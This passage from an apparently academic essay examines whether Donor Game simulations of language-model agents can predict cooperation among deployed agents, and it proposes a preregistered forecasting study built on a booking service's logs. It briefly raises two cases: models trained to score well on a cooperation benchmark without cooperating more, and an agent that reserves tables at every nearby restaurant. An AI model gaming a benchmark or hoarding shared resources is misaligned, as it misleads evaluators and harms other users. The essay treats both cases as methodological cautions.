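Ye and colleagues argue that scientific claims should be no stronger than the robustness audits that support them. They call for stricter testing of claims about mechanisms than of exploratory probes, and the strictest testing of claims about policies or interventions. They also call for stricter testing when a simulation is more open-ended or the stakes are higher. They wrote this rule for simulations of people, but it also makes sense for deployed agents if researchers add evidence about the deployment itself.

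A claim that agents can do something needs the least evidence. Ye and colleagues would still want to know that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. That standard may be too strict for deployed agents. If one unusual prompt makes a population of agents stop cooperating, and a company might plausibly use that prompt, the result is important to the company even if other prompts don't produce it. A possibility claim depends on whether the conditions of the run could occur in deployment, so the run would be most convincing if the agents had prompts and tools from real deployments.

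To explain why agents cooperate, researchers need a neutral control and experiments that switch the proposed cause on and off. They also need to check how the group outcome arises in each run, because the same outcome can come from a process that varies. In an example from Ye and colleagues, echo chambers form in every run, but agents move between clusters from one run to the next. For the Donor Game, researchers could check whether donors reward generous partners in every successful run or only in some. They would then need to compare the stages of this process with those in deployment.

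To compare models, researchers need a sample of the situations in which people will use them. Cartwright (2011) writes that simple generalisation requires many varied cases and a reason to believe the result will extend to new ones. If researchers draw ten prompts at random from those in use, and model A clearly cooperates more than model B on every one, they can be 95 per cent confident that A cooperates more on at least 74 per cent of the prompts in use. Ten prompts that the researchers wrote themselves wouldn't justify that figure. If A cooperates more only when agents can see each other's records, the ranking is what Ye and colleagues call "scope-limited", and a company whose agents have no such records shouldn't rely on it.

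Predictions about how much deployed agents will cooperate, or how a new rule will affect them, are among the policy claims that need the strongest audits, but an audit alone is not enough. A simulation might produce the same result under every prompt and model and still be wrong about deployment, because every version leaves out the fact that deployed agents work for somebody. Only a comparison with deployed agents could reveal such an error.

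### What defenders and critics of simulation get right

Defenders can reply that simulations are useful before they can predict anything. Wu and colleagues see simulations as mainly valuable for finding patterns and suggesting hypotheses. They cite Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which showed how a few simple rules can divide a community, though it reproduced no actual city. Donor Game runs are cheap, so researchers can use them to try many ideas and then study only the promising ones in expensive, realistic settings.

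Simulations can also refute general claims. If a developer claims that a population of agents will cooperate because each agent does so in individual tests, one simulated population that fails to cooperate under the developer's stated conditions is a counterexample. This holds whether or not any deployment works the same way, because the general claim covers the simulation too.

A simulation could serve as an early warning even if it is often wrong. Suppose that cooperation would break down in 10 per cent of planned deployments, and that a simulation flags 80 per cent of these but also 20 per cent of the others. Cooperation would then break down in only 31 per cent of the flagged deployments, but that is about three times the overall rate. It would break down in fewer than 3 per cent of the unflagged ones. A company could therefore examine the flagged deployments more closely before launch.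 But nobody knows these rates for any of the simulations, and one that flagged deployments at random would only waste the company's time.

Critics mainly object to this lack of evidence. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, argue that language models could make agents more realistic but revive old doubts about whether agent-based models are well grounded in data. Those doubts had limited the models' use in social science even when their rules were simple. As Ye and colleagues summarise the argument, language models add opaque behaviour, cultural biases, chance variation and sensitivity to prompts. A Claude agent's sensible explanation of why it donates 62 per cent can make the game look more realistic without making its outcome a better guide to behaviour outside the game.

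Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model* (2026), think that the problem would remain even if language models had no technical flaws. They start from the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads:

f(t) = (p + q × F(t)) × (1 − F(t))

In the formula, F is the share of people who already have the product, f is the rate at which others adopt it, p is the influence of advertising, and q is the influence of other people. Anyone can change q and see how adoption changes. Zeng and colleagues imagine replacing the formula with 100 language-model agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a sceptic called Stony.

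Each step of the simulation represents a year, but a conversation between two agents, Novy and Stony, lasts minutes. Most of what the agents say when they talk freely has nothing to do with the product, but restricting the topic and length makes the conversation unnatural. Telling agents to adopt the product once enough of their friends have it would solve the problem, but they would then have no need to talk. Zeng and colleagues conclude that such agents are often too detailed to be a useful simplification and too artificial to explain human behaviour. They still support using them where they fit.

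The objection that simulated agents are artificial is weak when the simulation is meant to represent a population of language-model agents. The objection that the simulations are too detailed still applies, because the fact that deployed agents are equally complicated doesn't help a researcher explain why simulated agents cooperate. The Donor Game partly avoids this problem by reducing each decision to a number, but strategies remain free text. The mismatch of time scales also remains, since nobody knows how much real time a generation represents.

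### When results expire

A result about one version of a model may not hold for the next. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* lists four strategies for applying animal research to people, one of which is to extrapolate between species because they are closely related. It argues that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar. For language models, a close relationship is weak evidence of similar mechanisms, because social behaviour can change between versions, as Fontana and colleagues found with Llama 2 and Llama 3.

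Cartwright describes the causal principles behind most policies as local and fragile. The principles depend on an underlying arrangement, and acting on them can change that arrangement. She notes that the econometrician David Hendry prefers simple forecasting models that adjust quickly to new data over more realistic causal models, because the economy changes too fast for the causal models. For the same reason, a record of what deployed agents did last month may predict their behavior next month better than a careful simulation of their predecessors.

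People's reactions to a result can also make it obsolete. Steel's example is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. Poor and rich villagers both benefited at first. Then landowners found that machines harvested the first crop faster than labourers could, so wages fell. Landowners also had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses they had used to secure workers. Similarly, if companies chose generous agents because of the Donor Game, somebody could earn more by deploying an agent that exploited them as their numbers grew.

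Turning the Donor Game into a benchmark would create another problem, because developers could train models to score well in it without making them any more cooperative in deployment. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a similar problem with cholesterol, which doctors might use to predict heart disease. Once cholesterol is an accepted predictor, companies develop drugs that lower it directly, and its old relationship with heart disease may no longer be reliable for predicting what the drugs achieve.

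Researchers can at least report the exact model version and settings, and repeat a small part of the experiment after each new model release. Five new Claude runs would cost about $51 in total. Researchers could use them to detect a large change in first-generation donations, but not to tell whether cooperation still grows over the generations.

### A study that could test prediction

Wu and colleagues object that many supposed predictions from language-model simulations are retrodictions, which reproduce past events that the model may have read about. Researchers could avoid this by registering their forecasts before the events happen. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, argues that asking whether an experiment is externally valid encourages poor reasoning about evidence. A better approach is to start with a question about the target and then ask what evidence would answer it,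 so researchers should choose the deployment they want to study before they choose the game to simulate.

Hughes's example of an agent that reserves a table at every nearby restaurant suggests a possible target. Suppose that a booking service lets agents make reservations in 40 cities. An agent that releases surplus tables early gives up some choice for its user but lets other customers book. The service's logs would show what share of surplus tables agents release at least a day ahead. The study could work as follows:

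1. The researchers draw a random sample of the agents active in each city, with their models and prompts. To protect users and trade secrets, they run all simulations on the service's own computers.
2. They run the Donor Game with each city's sample, and also a simulation of the booking task itself.
3. A donation of 50 per cent doesn't translate directly into a share of released tables, so they use past logs from 20 of the cities to estimate the relationship.
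4. They register forecasts for the other 20 cities for the coming month, with margins of error, and give them to an independent organisation.
5. They also register two simpler forecasts, one that repeats each city's rate from the previous month and one based on tests of single agents.
6. After the month ends, the independent organisation compares all the forecasts with the logs.

A forecast that repeats the previous month's rate would be hard to beat. If a simulation and this forecast were equally good, one or the other would come closer in at least 15 of the 20 cities only about 4 per cent of the time, so 15 would be a reasonable pass mark. A simulation with an 80 per cent chance of coming closer in each city would pass about four times in five, but one with a 65 per cent chance would pass only about one time in four, so detecting an advantage that modest would require more cities.

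If single-agent tests predict the logs as well as the simulations do, simulating interaction between agents has not improved the predictions. If the booking simulation predicts the logs well and the Donor Game does not, cooperation in one task is a poor guide to cooperation in another, even with the same models and prompts.

In a second month, the service could show agents one another's past release rates in ten of the test cities, chosen at random. The researchers would register in advance how much they expected this to raise the share of released tables. A simulation might correctly predict the effect of showing the records even if it failed to predict the usual rate in each city. It would then be useful for designing a marketplace, but not for estimating how cooperative agents already were.

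People sometimes cancel reservations themselves, so the study would have to count those cancellations separately in the logs. The cities may also not be fully independent, because most of the agents may run on the same few models, and an update to one model could change behaviour in every city on the same day. The researchers would have to record such updates and decide beforehand whether a forecast still counted after one. Repeating the study with each new generation of models, but with the old simulation results, would show how quickly the forecasts lose accuracy.
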